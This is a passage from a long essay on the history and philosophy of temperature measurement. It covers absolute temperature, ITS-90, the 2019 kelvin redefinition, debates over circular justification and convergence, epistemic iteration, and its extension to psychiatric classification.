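Thermodynamics offers a way out of the circularity that needs no first guess. Let θ be the reading on any thermometer that always gives the same reading at the same temperature and a higher reading when it is hotter. The thermometer can otherwise be a poor one. In *Theory of Heat* (1872), Maxwell imagined a mercury tube of uneven bore with degrees of unequal size, and called its reading the temperature "by the arbitrary scale of the thermometer".

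One mole of gas (a fixed number of molecules) has volume *V* at some pressure. μ is the fall in θ per unit of pressure lost in the plug, and *C* is the heat needed to warm the gas by one degree of θ at constant pressure.

1. The gas passes through the plug and loses a small pressure *p*. Its reading drops by μ*p*. Bringing it back to the old reading takes heat *C*μ*p*.
2. Now take the gas from the same starting state to the same final state by another route, a slow expansion against a piston with θ held constant. The energy of the gas changes by the same amount as before, but this time the gas does an extra amount of work *Vp* on the piston. It must therefore take in that much more heat, which makes (*V* + μ*C*)*p* in all.
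3. Make this expansion the first stroke of a tiny Carnot cycle whose cold reservoir is lower by dθ. At any given pressure the gas takes up (∂*V*/∂θ)dθ less room at the lower temperature, where ∂*V*/∂θ is its expansion per degree at constant pressure. The work of the cycle is this difference in volume times the pressure drop, or *p*(∂*V*/∂θ)dθ.
4. By Thomson's second definition, the work is the fraction d*T*/*T* of the heat taken in. Dividing the work by the heat removes *p* and leaves

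d*T*/*T* = (∂*V*/∂θ) dθ / (*V* + μ*C*).

An experimenter can measure everything on the right-hand side without knowing *T*, using the arbitrary thermometer, a pressure gauge, a way of measuring volume and a heater that supplies a known amount of energy. The size of the θ degree does not affect the result. If each degree is made twice as large, μ halves and *C* doubles, so their product stays the same. Adding up the right-hand side from melting ice to any other point gives the ratio of the two absolute temperatures.

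Joule and Thomson gave an equivalent relation in their paper. They also pointed out that no number of pressure, volume and thermometer readings can give absolute temperature on their own, because they don't show how much heat turned into work. A measurement of heat is also needed, such as the specific heat or the cooling in the plug. Regnault's comparisons included none, so he could not tell an even scale from an uneven one.

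The reasoning was therefore less circular than it looked. In this calculation the air readings only label states of the gas, so Joule and Thomson could have used any steady thermometer. Callendar and Le Chatelier had to solve the equation by successive guesses because they wrote φ as a formula in *T*, but a direct sum would have given the same answer.

Iteration in Chang's larger sense is still needed. Experimenters measure μ and *C* at a limited number of temperatures and fit a curve to the results, and the table's corrections up to 1,000 °C extrapolate from measurements made at ordinary temperatures. Better thermometers give better values of μ, which give a better scale. The derivation also assumes the two laws of thermodynamics, which physicists had come to trust partly through experiments with the thermometers they were now correcting. If the laws were false, different gases would generally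 lead to different absolute temperatures.

### The ice point from air

Air at atmospheric pressure shows how large the correction is. A constant-pressure air thermometer reads θ = 0 in melting ice and θ = 100 in boiling water. A mole of air fills about 22,400 cm³ at 0 °C and expands by 1/272.4 of that volume, or 82.2 cm³, for each degree rise in θ. If air were a perfect gas, its volume would reach zero 272.4 degrees below the ice point, and melting ice would be at 272.4 on the absolute scale.

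The cooling in the plug changes this. In units of volume, μ*C* for air is about 80 cm³ per mole at 0 °C. (Joule and Thomson's own figures give about 74 near 17 °C.) Dividing the top and bottom of the equation by 82.2 gives

d*T*/*T* = dθ / (272.4 + θ + μ*C*/82.2).

μ*C* falls from 80 at 0 °C to about 40 at 100 °C, so the last term shrinks from 0.97 to 0.49. If the fall is steady, summing from 0 to 100 gives boiling water an absolute temperature 1.3661 times that of melting ice. The two are 100 degrees apart, so melting ice is at 100 / 0.3661, or about 273.2. If μ*C* stayed at 80, *T* would simply be θ + 273.4.

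The correction moves the ice point by about 0.8 degrees and is not very sensitive to measurement errors. A 10 per cent error in μ*C* would shift the ice point by less than a tenth of a degree, because 80 is so small beside 22,400.

Air by itself cannot confirm that the method is right. The better check is whether gases that behave quite differently lead to the same ice point. *High Temperatures* gives one early set of calculations:

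| Gas | Ice point from the gas alone | Ice point after correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen | 273.08 | 272.8 |
| Air | 272.43 | 273.27 |
| Nitrogen | 273.13 | 273.2 |
| Carbon dioxide | 268.47 | 273.48 or 274.83 |

Before correction, the value from carbon dioxide was roughly four to five degrees below the others. One calculation brought it within a degree of them, and another overshot. The value from hydrogen moved slightly in the wrong direction. The handbook attributed these problems to uncertain measurements of the heat effect and recommended repeating Joule and Thomson's work with modern equipment. Better data on how gases expand and compress soon helped, and calculations published between 1903 and 1908 for hydrogen, nitrogen, air and carbon dioxide gave values between about 273.1 and 273.2.

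### The International Temperature Scale of 1990

*The Problem of Coordination* recounts that an international agreement in 1889 made a constant-volume hydrogen thermometer the standard. But few laboratories could run a gas thermometer well enough to use it as their everyday standard. From 1927, the International Committee of Weights and Measures instead issued a series of practical scales, each a procedure that any well-equipped laboratory could follow.

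The current scale, the International Temperature Scale of 1990 (ITS-90), gives exact values to fourteen fixed points, from the triple point of hydrogen at 13.8033 K to the freezing point of copper at 1357.77 K. Several of the fixed points are triple points, the single temperature and pressure at which a substance's solid, liquid and vapour exist together. Between most of the fixed points, laboratories measure the electrical resistance of a platinum wire and convert it to a temperature with prescribed formulas. They use helium thermometers in extreme cold. Above the freezing point of silver, they use radiation thermometers, which measure the light a hot body gives off.

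The instructions would have looked familiar to the Royal Society's committee of 1776. They correct for air pressure and for how deep the thermometer sits in the sample, and they specify whether to take the reading while the sample is melting or freezing. Gallium is the only metal on the list that laboratories measure while it melts.

ITS-90 approximates absolute temperature, and metrologists have since measured the gap between the two. Estimates published in 2010 put it at 0.1 thousandths of a degree at the triple point of water. It reaches 8 thousandths near 130 K, 10 near 430 K and 46 near 1150 K. Laboratories accept these errors because everyone who follows the procedure makes the same ones, so their results can be compared.

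The problem of overlapping scales returned at very low temperatures. In 2000 the committee adopted a separate provisional scale for temperatures below 1 K. It disagreed with the existing scale between 0.65 K and 1 K, where both apply, by more than metrologists could accept. A new scale based on the vapour pressure of helium-3, a rare light form of helium, later dealt with the mismatch.

### The kelvin since 2019

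In 1954 an international conference defined the kelvin by a single fixed point, setting the triple point of water at exactly 273.16 K. Joule and Thomson had said that using a single fixed point was better in principle. The ice point is 0.01 degrees lower than the triple point, so 0 °C is 273.15 K.

This still tied the unit to one substance, and to the purity of the water in a particular glass cell. In 2019 metrologists redefined the kelvin by fixing a constant of nature, the Boltzmann constant *k*, at exactly 1.380649 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. This constant relates the temperature of a gas at thermal equilibrium to the average energy of its molecules.

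Before 2019, physicists had measured *k* as carefully as they could, mostly with thermometers that relied on the triple point of water. The new definition fixed *k* at the value they had found, so that the size of the kelvin did not noticeably change. The triple point is now a measured temperature, still 273.16 K but with an uncertainty of about a ten-thousandth of a degree.

Because *k* has a fixed value, a laboratory can measure temperature without comparing its instrument with any fixed point. Physicists call an instrument that does this a primary thermometer. One type measures the speed of sound in a gas made of single atoms, such as argon. In a perfect gas of this kind the speed *c* satisfies

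*c*² = 5*kT* / 3*m*,

where *m* is the mass of one atom. Argon at the triple point of water carries sound at about 308 metres a second. Real argon is not perfect either, so experimenters take readings at lower and lower pressures and work out the speed that the gas would have at zero pressure. Another type measures the faint electrical noise that heat produces in a resistor. At the extreme, physicists have measured the temperature of laser-cooled caesium atoms by letting them drift. A speed of 7 millimetres a second corresponds to less than a millionth of a kelvin.

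ITS-90 stayed in use after the redefinition because the change was far smaller than the scale's own uncertainties. Metrologists expect better primary thermometers to gradually replace it.

### Water no longer boils at 100 °C

As long as the scale was fixed at the boiling point of water, water boiled at exactly 100 °C at normal atmospheric pressure by definition. At that pressure, a thermometer calibrated to ITS-90 now reads about 99.974 °C in boiling water, and the best measurements on the thermodynamic scale give 99.984 °C.

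The 1954 definition made this possible because it left the boiling point to be measured. One could reply that the change is only one of convention. If physicists had kept a degree equal to a hundredth of the interval between ice and steam, water would still boil at exactly 100, and ice would melt at about 273.2 on the absolute scale instead of 273.15.

The choice of definition decides which number has to change, but no definition could have kept both boiling water at 100 °C and melting ice at 273.15 K. Those values would make the ratio of their absolute temperatures 1.36610, and the measured ratio is 1.36604. Physicists began by marking thermometers in boiling water, and they eventually built instruments accurate enough to detect an error of a few parts in a hundred thousand in the numbers they had given to those marks.

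## What agreement between instruments proves

Metrologists put the boiling point of water at 99.984 °C, and they mean this as a fact about water. A sceptic could reply that the figure only describes their instruments. Each generation of makers adjusted its thermometers to match older ones or each other, and nobody ever compared a thermometer with temperature itself. How much anyone can claim for the scale depends on what this kind of agreement proves.

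### The circularity argument

We can set out the sceptic's objection in five steps:

1. A thermometer reading gives us a reason to believe something about temperature only if we have a reason to trust the thermometer.
2. The only reasons to trust a thermometer are measured temperatures, or theories of heat that rest on measured temperatures.
3. Every measured temperature is a reading from some thermometer.
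4. People have made a finite number of thermometers, so anyone who keeps asking for reasons must eventually come back to a reading they have already used.
5. Reasons that lead back to themselves support nothing.

If all five are true, thermometer readings have never justified any belief about temperature. The problem extends beyond heat. Chang, in a passage quoted in NYU's slides, describes it as a conflict between science, in which observations depend on theories, and empiricist philosophy, in which observations are supposed to justify those theories.

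An operationalist such as Bridgman rejects step 1, because a reading that defines its own quantity needs no further support. Foundationalists reject step 2, because they hold that some beliefs justify themselves and support all the others. For temperature, the natural candidates are sensations of hot and cold, which is where the makers of thermoscopes began.

Sensations make a poor foundation, though. Someone who moves one hand from cold water and the other from hot water into the same bowl believes that the water is both warm and cool, and at least one of those beliefs is false. The narrower claim "this feels warm to my left hand" is nearly certain, but it doesn't describe the water. A more modest foundationalist might treat sensations as evidence that other evidence can override. Even then, sensations can only rank temperatures. Nobody can feel whether the step from 10 to 20 °C equals the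 step from 20 to 30 °C, so sensations can't support the numbers on the scale.

Coherentists reject step 5. They say that no belief justifies itself, and that we are entitled to a belief when it belongs to a system of beliefs that support one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry says this requires two things of measurement. The values must fit background theory, which gives us grounds for thinking that the instruments measure the intended quantity. Different instruments in different surroundings must also give consistent results, which suggests that the results reflect the object being measured and not a particular instrument.

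The usual objection to coherentism is that more than one system can be coherent. Someone could replace every air-thermometer reading *t* with *t*²/100 and rewrite every law of heat to match. The laws would be uglier, but they would still be consistent with each other and with every reading.

Step 2 is also weaker than it looks. Regnault could reject mercury thermometers without knowing the temperature of any bath, because he only needed to know that the thermometers were in the same bath. Likewise, the formula that gives absolute temperature from any steady thermometer uses that thermometer's readings only as labels. But neither fully answers the sceptic, because Regnault's test could only reject instruments and the formula assumes the laws of thermodynamics.

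### Progress without a test for truth

Chang thinks coherentism shows its real potential as "a philosophy of progress, rather than justification", and he does not try to show that a coherent system must be true. Investigators may adopt an existing system that they suspect is imperfect, without first refuting the sceptic.

The circularity argument looks weaker once we put the thermometers in order of time. Trust in Regnault's air thermometer depended on the mercury thermometer that measured the temperature of his connecting tubes, then on the committee's rules for marking the boiling point, and eventually on the human hand. The chain leads to cruder instruments, not back to the air thermometer. The hand is not a foundation either, because people later used thermoscopes to correct it.

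Philosophers draw up different lists of the qualities that Chang uses to judge progress. Thomas Kuhn's includes accuracy and fruitfulness, while William Lycan's includes conservativeness, meaning respect for what people already believe. The qualities can also conflict. For example, Regnault's air thermometer gave more consistent readings than a mercury one but was much harder to use.

Chang leaves out truth because it "cannot serve as a usable criterion of judgement". He went further in *Scientific Progress* (2007), writing that truth in the sense of correspondence to reality "is beyond our reach".

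Accuracy usually means closeness to the true value, but metrologists have a definition that doesn't depend on one, so accuracy can stay on the list while truth is left off. They call a result accurate when the values that people could reasonably assign to the quantity, given the data and what else they know, lie close together. They can estimate this without knowing the true value, but thermometers that share an undetected fault would count as accurate by this definition.

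Chang argues that research has to start within some tradition, but the tradition doesn't determine where the research goes, and one tradition can have several successful continuations. He calls this "pluralistic traditionalism". He accepts the drawback that two groups of physicists could each make progress and end up with different scales.

Chang's later work gives reality a larger role. In *Pragmatism, Perspectivism, and the Historicity of Science*, he uses "operational coherence" for actions that fit together well enough to achieve an aim, such as lighting a match or running a satellite navigation system. Nature can make such actions fail however consistent our beliefs are, and Chang thinks this is the only way it affects what we know. He calls a statement true in given circumstances if a coherent activity needs people to believe it. Truth on this view comes in degrees and has a domain,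 so "water boils at 100 °C" is true for cooks but not for metrologists.

It can be hard to tell which beliefs an activity needs. Carnot worked out his theory of engines while believing that heat passes through an engine without loss, and in 1824 that belief must have seemed essential. Around 1850, Clausius and then Thomson rebuilt the theory without it.

### Van Fraassen's two vantage points

Van Fraassen also thinks the circle is harmless. As Tal summarises his view, we can see this from above, by looking back at the history with today's science, or from within, by looking at each step as it appeared to the people who took it.

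Regnault's sulphur dioxide thermometer read almost 3 degrees lower than his air thermometer in the same hot bath. We can now explain the difference. Sulphur dioxide molecules attract each other strongly, so the gas departs further from the ideal-gas law than air does. In 1847, Regnault had only the readings and the fact that air thermometers agreed with each other. He had good reasons for choosing air, though not the ones we would give today.

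Van Fraassen denies that we can take a third position, an "impossible god-like view" from which we could inspect nature, theory and measurement separately and check that they match. He says that from either of the other two positions we can see theory and instruments fit each other better over time, and that we should ask for no more success than this.

Hindsight can be misleading, however, because we explain the early thermometer makers' success with theories that their thermometers helped to establish. If the history had gone wrong in a way that nobody could detect, we would now have a different theory of heat, and we might use it to explain their success just as confidently.

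### Isaac's fixed point realism

Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, accepts Chang's and van Fraassen's history but not their conclusion. He argues that successful measurement gives us information about the world independently of our interests, even when the instruments were developed through a circular process. He looks for two signs of success.

Convergence occurs when methods that rest on different theoretical assumptions arrive at the same value. If a result depended on one method's assumptions, methods with other assumptions should give different results. Isaac quotes the historian George Smith as saying that for methods to converge, "the empirical world has to cooperate".

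The other is growing precision, meaning that repeated measurements fall closer together. Isaac contrasts this with classification. When biologists disagree about whether guinea pigs are rodents, or astronomers about whether Pluto is a planet, they can always settle the matter by redrawing a boundary. But if two thermometers read 101.2 and 100.0, nobody can shrink the difference by redefining a word, because arithmetic fixed the distances between numbers before anyone used them for temperature. If nature is unstable where we measure it, no convention will bring the readings together.

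Isaac concludes that the values we get from successful measurement correspond to objective fixed points. He uses "fixed point" more broadly than thermometer makers do, to mean any stable feature of the world that stands in definite numerical relations to others, including absolute zero. His view, which he calls fixed point realism, is weaker than ordinary scientific realism because it does not require our theories of heat to be true. He says those theories may change completely while the boiling point of water and the freezing point of oxygen keep their places relative to each other.

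The history of the scale supports part of this, since the numbers did outlast the caloric theory. But the relative distances between fixed points depend on a choice that Isaac's argument does not settle. On Thomson's 1854 scale, the step from 0 to 100 °C equals the step from 100 to 200 °C. On his 1848 scale, the second step is only about three-quarters as large as the first. He based both on the same perfect engine, and each converts exactly into the other.

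Isaac could reasonably reply that two scales with an exact conversion between them describe the same facts. But a mercury scale also converts into an alcohol scale, so all the scales would then share only the order of the fixed points. To say more about the distances between those points, we need a reason to prefer one scale, and physicists got theirs from thermodynamics. Convergence therefore supports the claim that melting ice and boiling water each have a stable temperature better than it supports a claim about how far apart those temperatures are.

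### Testing the view on boiling water

Chang treats the boiling point as partly manufactured, because people chose the vessels, pressures and thermometer positions. Isaac replies that the measurements forced these choices. Once investigators saw that water boiled at different readings in glass and metal vessels, they had to take the difference into account, so they chose the conditions that made it smallest.

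Choosing conditions because they reduce disagreement is dangerous. A thermometer maker who kept only the butter samples that melted at one mark would get a precise but meaningless melting point for butter. The Royal Society committee avoided this because its rules for the steam point did not refer to the result, so its trials could have come out differently. As Isaac says, the stability it found came from water and steam.

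The case also shows that people can misidentify what a stable number describes, since the steady figure turned out to describe saturated steam and not the act of boiling. Isaac allows that our descriptions of fixed points may be wrong even when the values are right. Aitken's dust-free steam showed a further limit, which is that the steam point depended on local conditions nobody had noticed, though not on anyone's interests.

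### Avogadro's number

Avogadro's number is the number of particles in a mole of any substance, about 6.02 × 10²³. It suits Isaac's argument better than temperature does, because physicists measured it by methods that have little in common. The French physicist Jean Perrin described thirteen of them, according to *Towards a Mutually Beneficial Integration of History and Philosophy of Science*. His most famous experiments used Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid as molecules strike them.

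The American physicist Robert Millikan used falling and rising drops of oil to find *e*, the charge of one electron. The charge on a mole of electrons, *F*, was already known from passing currents through solutions, at about 96,500 coulombs. Since *F* = *Ne*, dividing it by the modern value of *e* gives

*N* = 96,485 / (1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹) = 6.02 × 10²³.

Perrin used Brownian motion as evidence, while Millikan found it a nuisance because it disturbed his drops. Others got similar values of *N* from the light of hot bodies and from the blue of the sky. Isaac notes that all these methods assume matter consists of particles, so their agreement is not independent evidence that it does. But none of them assumes the value of *N*, so he takes their agreement as evidence that the value is real.

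The values of *N* in Perrin's 1913 book *Atoms* agreed only loosely, ranging from about 6.0 to 7.5 × 10²³. Even that agreement is impressive for a number that might have been a thousand times larger or smaller. By 2014 physicists had measured *N* to more than nine significant figures.

van Fraassen (2008), in *The perils of Perrin, in the hands of philosophers*, interprets the episode differently. He thinks Perrin's achievement was to connect the quantities in the theory of molecules to measurements. He takes two requirements from the mathematician Hermann Weyl. Scientists must be able to determine every quantity in a theory from observations, and every way of determining it must give the same result. They may use the theory itself in the calculation, and Perrin did. He assumed that a visible grain has the same average energy as a single molecule, which he called plausible but could not prove.

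On this reading, agreement shows that the theory of molecules was in good working order, and whether molecules are real is a further question. Van Fraassen gives examples of the agreement failing. In the 1820s Jean-Baptiste Dumas measured the densities of mercury and sulphur vapour and got results that did not fit Avogadro's hypothesis. He later said he would like to erase the word "atom" from science. If molecules were smooth, hard spheres, the ratio between two kinds of specific heat in gases should have been 1.67, but experiments gave 1.4, and in 1860 James Clerk Maxwell thought this overturned the whole hypothesis.

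These failures matter more than the dispute about realism for deciding what agreement proves. They show that using the theory to get the numbers did not guarantee that the numbers would agree.

### The gauge that certifies itself

The epistemologists Jonathan Vogel, in 2000, and Stewart Cohen, in 2002, described a way of gaining trust in an instrument that is plainly worthless. Vogel's example is a driver, Roxanne, who believes her petrol gauge without ever having checked it. One day the gauge reads "full", and she reasons as follows:

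1. The gauge reads "full".
2. The tank is full. (She believes this because of the gauge.)
3. So the gauge was right this time.

She does this every day for a month, finds that the gauge was right every time, and concludes that it is reliable. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Vogel aimed the example at reliabilism, the view that a belief counts as knowledge if a reliable process produced it. If the gauge is reliable, a reliabilist seems forced to accept each of her steps, and so her conclusion. Cohen argued that the same problem affects any theory that lets us learn from a source before we have reason to think it reliable.

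This looks like a problem for Chang's account, in which investigators also begin by trusting instruments that nobody has shown to be reliable. Some of them reasoned like Roxanne. Gmelin, for example, dismissed a report of frozen mercury because his own mercury thermometer had shown much lower temperatures, and he thought its mercury had stayed liquid.

Regnault's comparison was different because it could have failed. Roxanne gets her belief about the tank from the gauge, so the two match whatever the gauge reads. Regnault's two air thermometers had separate bulbs and different amounts of air, and nothing in his method guaranteed that they would agree. His mercury thermometers had failed the same kind of test by 6.5 degrees.

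The philosopher Clark Glymour made this into a rule, which van Fraassen adapts. Scientists can use a hypothesis to interpret the evidence for it, but the evidence supports the hypothesis only if the same measurements could have given a result that refuted it. Van Fraassen's example is the gas law *PV* = *RT*, where *R* is an unknown constant. Suppose one measurement gives *P* = 2, *V* = 3 and *T* = 30. Then *R* must be 6/30 = 0.2. This does not test the law, because some value of *R* would have fitted any reading. If a second measurement gives *P* = 3, *V* = 1 and *T* = 15, *R* is 3/15 = 0.2 again, and the law has passed a test. If *T* had been 11, *R* would have been about 0.27, and no single value would have fitted both measurements.

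A thermometer with only two marks is like the gas law after one measurement, since any liquid can be made to fit them.

Glymour's rule does not remove every danger, as van Fraassen admits. A test that can detect one kind of error may miss another. If Roxanne's car had two dials connected to one sensor in the tank, they would disagree when a needle stuck but not when the sensor broke. Similarly, Regnault's test could detect irregular air thermometers but not an unevenness common to all of them.

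### How much agreement is worth

A simple calculation shows how much difference a common fault makes. Suppose each of two instruments is wrong 20 per cent of the time, independently of the other, and that a wrong reading is equally likely to be any of ten values. There are two ways for them to agree:

- Both are right, with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.
- Both are wrong and show the same wrong value, with probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 1/10 = 0.004.

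When they agree, the probability that they are right is therefore 0.64 / 0.644, or about 99.4 per cent, even though each instrument is mediocre on its own.

This supports Isaac's point about precision, because two instruments are less likely to agree by accident on a finer scale. If there were only one possible wrong value, as with a yes-or-no question, the figure would be 94.1 per cent. With a hundred possible wrong values, it would be 99.94 per cent.

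Now suppose that in 10 per cent of cases something makes both instruments show the same wrong value, and that in the other 90 per cent they behave as before. Overall, they agree and are right with probability 0.9 × 0.64 = 0.576, and they agree and are wrong with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.004 = 0.1036. The probability that they are right when they agree falls to 0.576 / 0.6796, or about 85 per cent. A finer scale hardly helps, because even with infinitely many possible wrong values the figure would be only 85.2 per cent.

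The common error also raises each instrument's overall error rate to 28 per cent. If we keep that rate at 20 per cent, about 88 per cent of the readings on which the instruments agree are correct. They then agree 81 per cent of the time, compared with 64 per cent when their errors were independent. Someone who judged them only by how often they agreed would prefer the pair with the shared error.

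Adding instruments makes this worse, if the shared error affects all of them. The table gives the probability that a unanimous reading is right:

| Number of instruments | Independent errors | With a 10 per cent shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.4% | 85% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 82% |
| 5 | over 99.99% | 75% |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 49% |

Ten instruments that are each wrong a fifth of the time will rarely all be right at once if their errors are independent. When all ten agree, there is a serious possibility that they share a cause of error.

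Real thermometers err by small amounts, and the same thing happens with them. Suppose each reading is

reading = *T* + *b* + ε,

where *T* is the true temperature, *b* is an error common to all the thermometers and ε is each one's own error. When we subtract one reading from another, *T* and *b* both cancel, so a comparison between thermometers contains no information about *b*. Averaging doesn't remove it either. If the individual errors are typically 0.3 degrees and *b* is 0.2, the average of a hundred thermometers will look accurate to 0.03 degrees and will be wrong by 0.2. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises this as a reason to doubt that convergence indicates truth.

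Millikan's oil-drop experiment is a well-known example of a shared error. His 1913 value for the charge of the electron was about 0.6 per cent too low, roughly three times the error he allowed for, mainly because he used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. The calculation for every drop used that figure, so timing more drops could not reveal the mistake. Physicists found it around 1930 by measuring the charge with X-rays and crystals, which does not involve the viscosity of air.

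Rewarding agreement can also hide a shared error. The world's standard time is a weighted average of many atomic clocks, and clocks that have stayed close to the average get more weight. Isaac argues that nobody can fudge this, because the average is steady only if the clocks are. But if most of the clocks drifted together, a clock that kept perfect time would lose weight. Isaac also points out that laboratories check the average against caesium atoms, which is the more important safeguard here.

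Convergence is strong evidence only when we have reason to think that the methods do not share their errors. That reason has to come from knowing how the instruments work, not from their readings. For example, we know that crystal measurements do not depend on the viscosity of air. We first have to rule out a common error as the explanation for the convergence, so Isaac's claim that convergence gives evidence for fixed points without any inference to the best explanation seems too strong.

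Metrologists required results from at least two fundamentally different methods, each with an uncertainty below three parts in a million, before they fixed the Boltzmann constant in 2019. Some laboratories measured the speed of sound in a gas, others the electrical properties of helium, and others the noise in a resistor. A fault in a microphone or a resistor could not have affected all three methods. But all three assume the laws of thermodynamics and statistical physics, so an error in those laws would show up only if it changed the results by different amounts.

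## When repeated correction converges, and how failure shows

Even a single procedure can seem confirmed when an experimenter repeatedly corrects it and the results settle on a value. Callendar and Le Chatelier's corrections to the air thermometer settled within two rounds. A simpler problem, which Gabriel Daniel Fahrenheit met when mixing fluids, shows why results settle and what this can hide.

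### Fahrenheit's mixing vessel

Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids that started at different temperatures. According to NYU's slides, the vessel changes the result, because a cold vessel takes heat from the mixture and a hot one adds some. He could avoid this by first bringing the vessel to the mixture's temperature, but that is the temperature he was trying to find. Chang's solution is to start with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measure the mixture, bring the vessel to the measured temperature, and repeat.

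Suppose the fluids are equal amounts of water at 0 and 100 degrees, and warming the vessel takes a tenth as much heat as warming all the water. The vessel then acts like an extra tenth of a share of water. If it starts at temperature *v*, the mixture settles at

*T* = (50 + 0.1*v*) / 1.1.

Starting halfway would give the right answer, 50, at once. (With two different fluids, halfway would only be a first guess.) Starting as badly as possible, with the vessel at 0, the results are 45.5, 49.6 and 49.96. The same equation can be written as

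*T* − 50 = (*v* − 50) / 11,

so each run passes on only an eleventh of the previous error.

Now suppose that every run also loses one degree to the air:

| Run | No heat loss | One degree lost per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45.45 | 44.45 |
| 2 | 49.59 | 48.50 |
| 3 | 49.96 | 48.86 |
| 4 | 50.00 | 48.90 |

The second series settles just as neatly, at 48.9, so an experimenter who saw only that column would have no reason to suspect an error. Repetition removes the error from the starting point, but heat loss introduces error again in every run.

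To find the loss, the experimenter has to change something that affects it. A vessel of the same shape but twice as wide holds eight times as much water and has four times the surface, so the water should cool by about half a degree per run instead of one. If nothing else changes, the series now settles at 49.45, so the two final values can't both be right. Doubling the width halved the loss and raised the result by 0.55, so halving the loss repeatedly should raise the result by another 0.55 in total, to 50.

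A small change between runs can also be misleading. Suppose the vessel is so heavy that it takes ten times as much heat to warm as the water does. Starting from 0, the first two results are 4.5 and 8.7. Before rounding, they differ by 4.1 degrees, the same as with the light vessel. But the second result is 0.4 degrees from the right answer with the light vessel and 41 degrees from it with the heavy one. The experimenter needs at least a third run to see how quickly the changes are shrinking.

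### Newton's method

Chang compares epistemic iteration to a procedure in mathematics, Newton's method for finding a root of a function, a value of *x* at which *f*(*x*) = 0. It starts from a guess and improves it by the rule

new *x* = *x* − *f*(*x*) / *f*′(*x*),

where *f*′(*x*) is the slope of the curve at *x*. To find the square root of 2, take *f*(*x*) = *x*² − 2 and start from 1. The guesses are 1.5, 1.4167 and 1.41422, which is already correct to five figures.

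The method can fail in several ways. Starting at 0 gives no second guess, because the curve is flat there and the rule divides by zero. With *x*³ − 2*x* + 2, guesses that start at 0 alternate between 0 and 1 forever, although the function has a root near −1.77. With *x*² + 1, which has no real root, the guesses never converge.

Even when the guesses settle, the starting point may determine which answer they settle on. *x*² − 2 has two roots, and starting from −1 leads to −1.41422 rather than the positive root. In *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science*, Mckilliam (2025) worries about this case because people who begin with slightly different assumptions could each make steady progress towards different answers.

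Mathematicians can check an estimate of the square root of 2 directly, by squaring 1.41422 and seeing that the result is very nearly 2, but thermometer makers had no such check.

### Absolute zero from melting ice

Sometimes the results don't settle at all. One example comes from Irvine's caloric theory, in which a body's heat is its capacity times its absolute temperature. Water has a larger capacity than ice, so melting ice has to take in heat merely to stay at the same temperature. If *L* is this heat, *c*ᵢ and *c*ᵥ are the capacities of ice and water, and *Z* is the number of degrees between absolute zero and the melting point, then

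*Z* = *L* / (*c*ᵥ − *c*ᵢ).

If the capacity of water is taken as 1, *L* is about 80 for degrees Celsius. Absolute zero is then 800 degrees below freezing if the capacity of ice is 0.9, but 400 degrees below if it is 0.8, so a small error in measuring the capacity of ice has a large effect on the result.

Irvine's followers could apply the same reasoning to chemical mixtures that give out heat, such as sulphuric acid and water. Lavoisier and Laplace, who doubted the theory, tried this in the 1780s and got values for absolute zero from about 1,500 to 3,000 degrees below freezing. Dalton, who accepted the theory, made ten calculations and settled on roughly 3,000 °C below freezing. The modern value is 273 °C below freezing.

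Poor measurements certainly caused some of the scatter, but better ones would not have saved the theory. With the modern capacity of ice, about 0.5, the formula puts absolute zero 160 degrees below the ice point. Boiling water takes in about 540 units of heat while its capacity falls by half, so the formula puts absolute zero more than 1,000 degrees *above* the boiling point. By contrast, the ice-point values from different gases converged as the measurements improved.

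Averaging the caloric values, or picking one in the middle, would not have helped either, because they were not estimates of the same number.

### Psychiatric diagnosis

Thermometry's success has encouraged people in other fields to use it as a model. Kendler's *An historical framework for psychiatric nosology* (2009) applies epistemic iteration to the classification of mental illness. Psychiatrists periodically revise their diagnostic manuals, and Kendler wants them to change a diagnosis only when there is convincing evidence that the new criteria work better than the old. They would judge this by agreed tests, such as genetics, brain imaging, response to treatment and the later course of the illness.

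He argues that the starting point was partly an accident. Emil Kraepelin, for example, classified psychoses by how they developed over the years, and could not have known that this was the right feature to choose. Until 2013, the American criteria for schizophrenia gave special weight to hearing voices that comment on the patient's actions or talk to each other. Willy Mayer-Gross, a Jewish psychiatrist who fled the Nazis in 1933, brought this idea from Heidelberg to Britain, where he taught it, and the British psychiatrist John Wing later built it into a standard interview. Robert Spitzer adopted it in the United States in the 1970s because evidence showed that clinicians could assess these symptoms reliably.

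Reliability here resembles Regnault's comparability. It shows that two clinicians who see the same patient will probably record the same symptom, but not that patients with the symptom share an illness.

Kendler is nevertheless optimistic. As long as every revision improves on the last, he writes, "the logic is relentless", and iteration will reach the right classification from any starting point. *Epistemic iteration as a historical model for psychiatric nosology* (Kendler, 2012) discusses the model's "promises and limitations", but a footnote to the 2009 essay already gives a serious limitation. Kendler assumes that today's diagnoses are broadly correct. If they are radically wrong, he says, iteration will not fix them and psychiatry will need a revolution.

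Error can also shrink with every revision without approaching zero. If a classification's errors run 10, 8, 7, 6.5 and 6.25, with each improvement half the size of the one before, the error never falls below 6. In Fahrenheit's vessel, each run removes the same fraction of the remaining error, so the error does approach zero.

Another danger is that rival schools of psychiatry take turns rewriting the manual to fit their own ideas of mental illness, so that it changes a great deal without improving. Kendler expects something in between, which he calls "wobbly iterations", as psychiatrists shift the weight they give to different kinds of evidence.

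Kendler points out that thermometer makers could judge progress more easily because they could check how well thermometers agreed with one another. They also started with a sense of hot and cold that put most things in the same order for everyone. Psychiatry's early classifications were more like those of the botanists Kendler describes, who sorted plants by fruit, flower or general form. Each system was consistent, but the systems disagreed and nobody had a neutral way to choose between them. The same difficulty applies to Kendler's *Toward a limited realism for psychiatric nosology*, which bases a limited realism about diagnoses on the coherence theory of truth, because two incompatible systems can both be coherent.

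### Measuring conscious awareness

In a typical experiment on conscious perception, a shape flashes on a screen, and the participant says which shape it was and whether they saw it or guessed. This gives researchers two kinds of evidence, the participant's performance and their report, which can conflict. People with blindsight, for example, identify objects in part of their visual field better than chance, but say they see nothing there.

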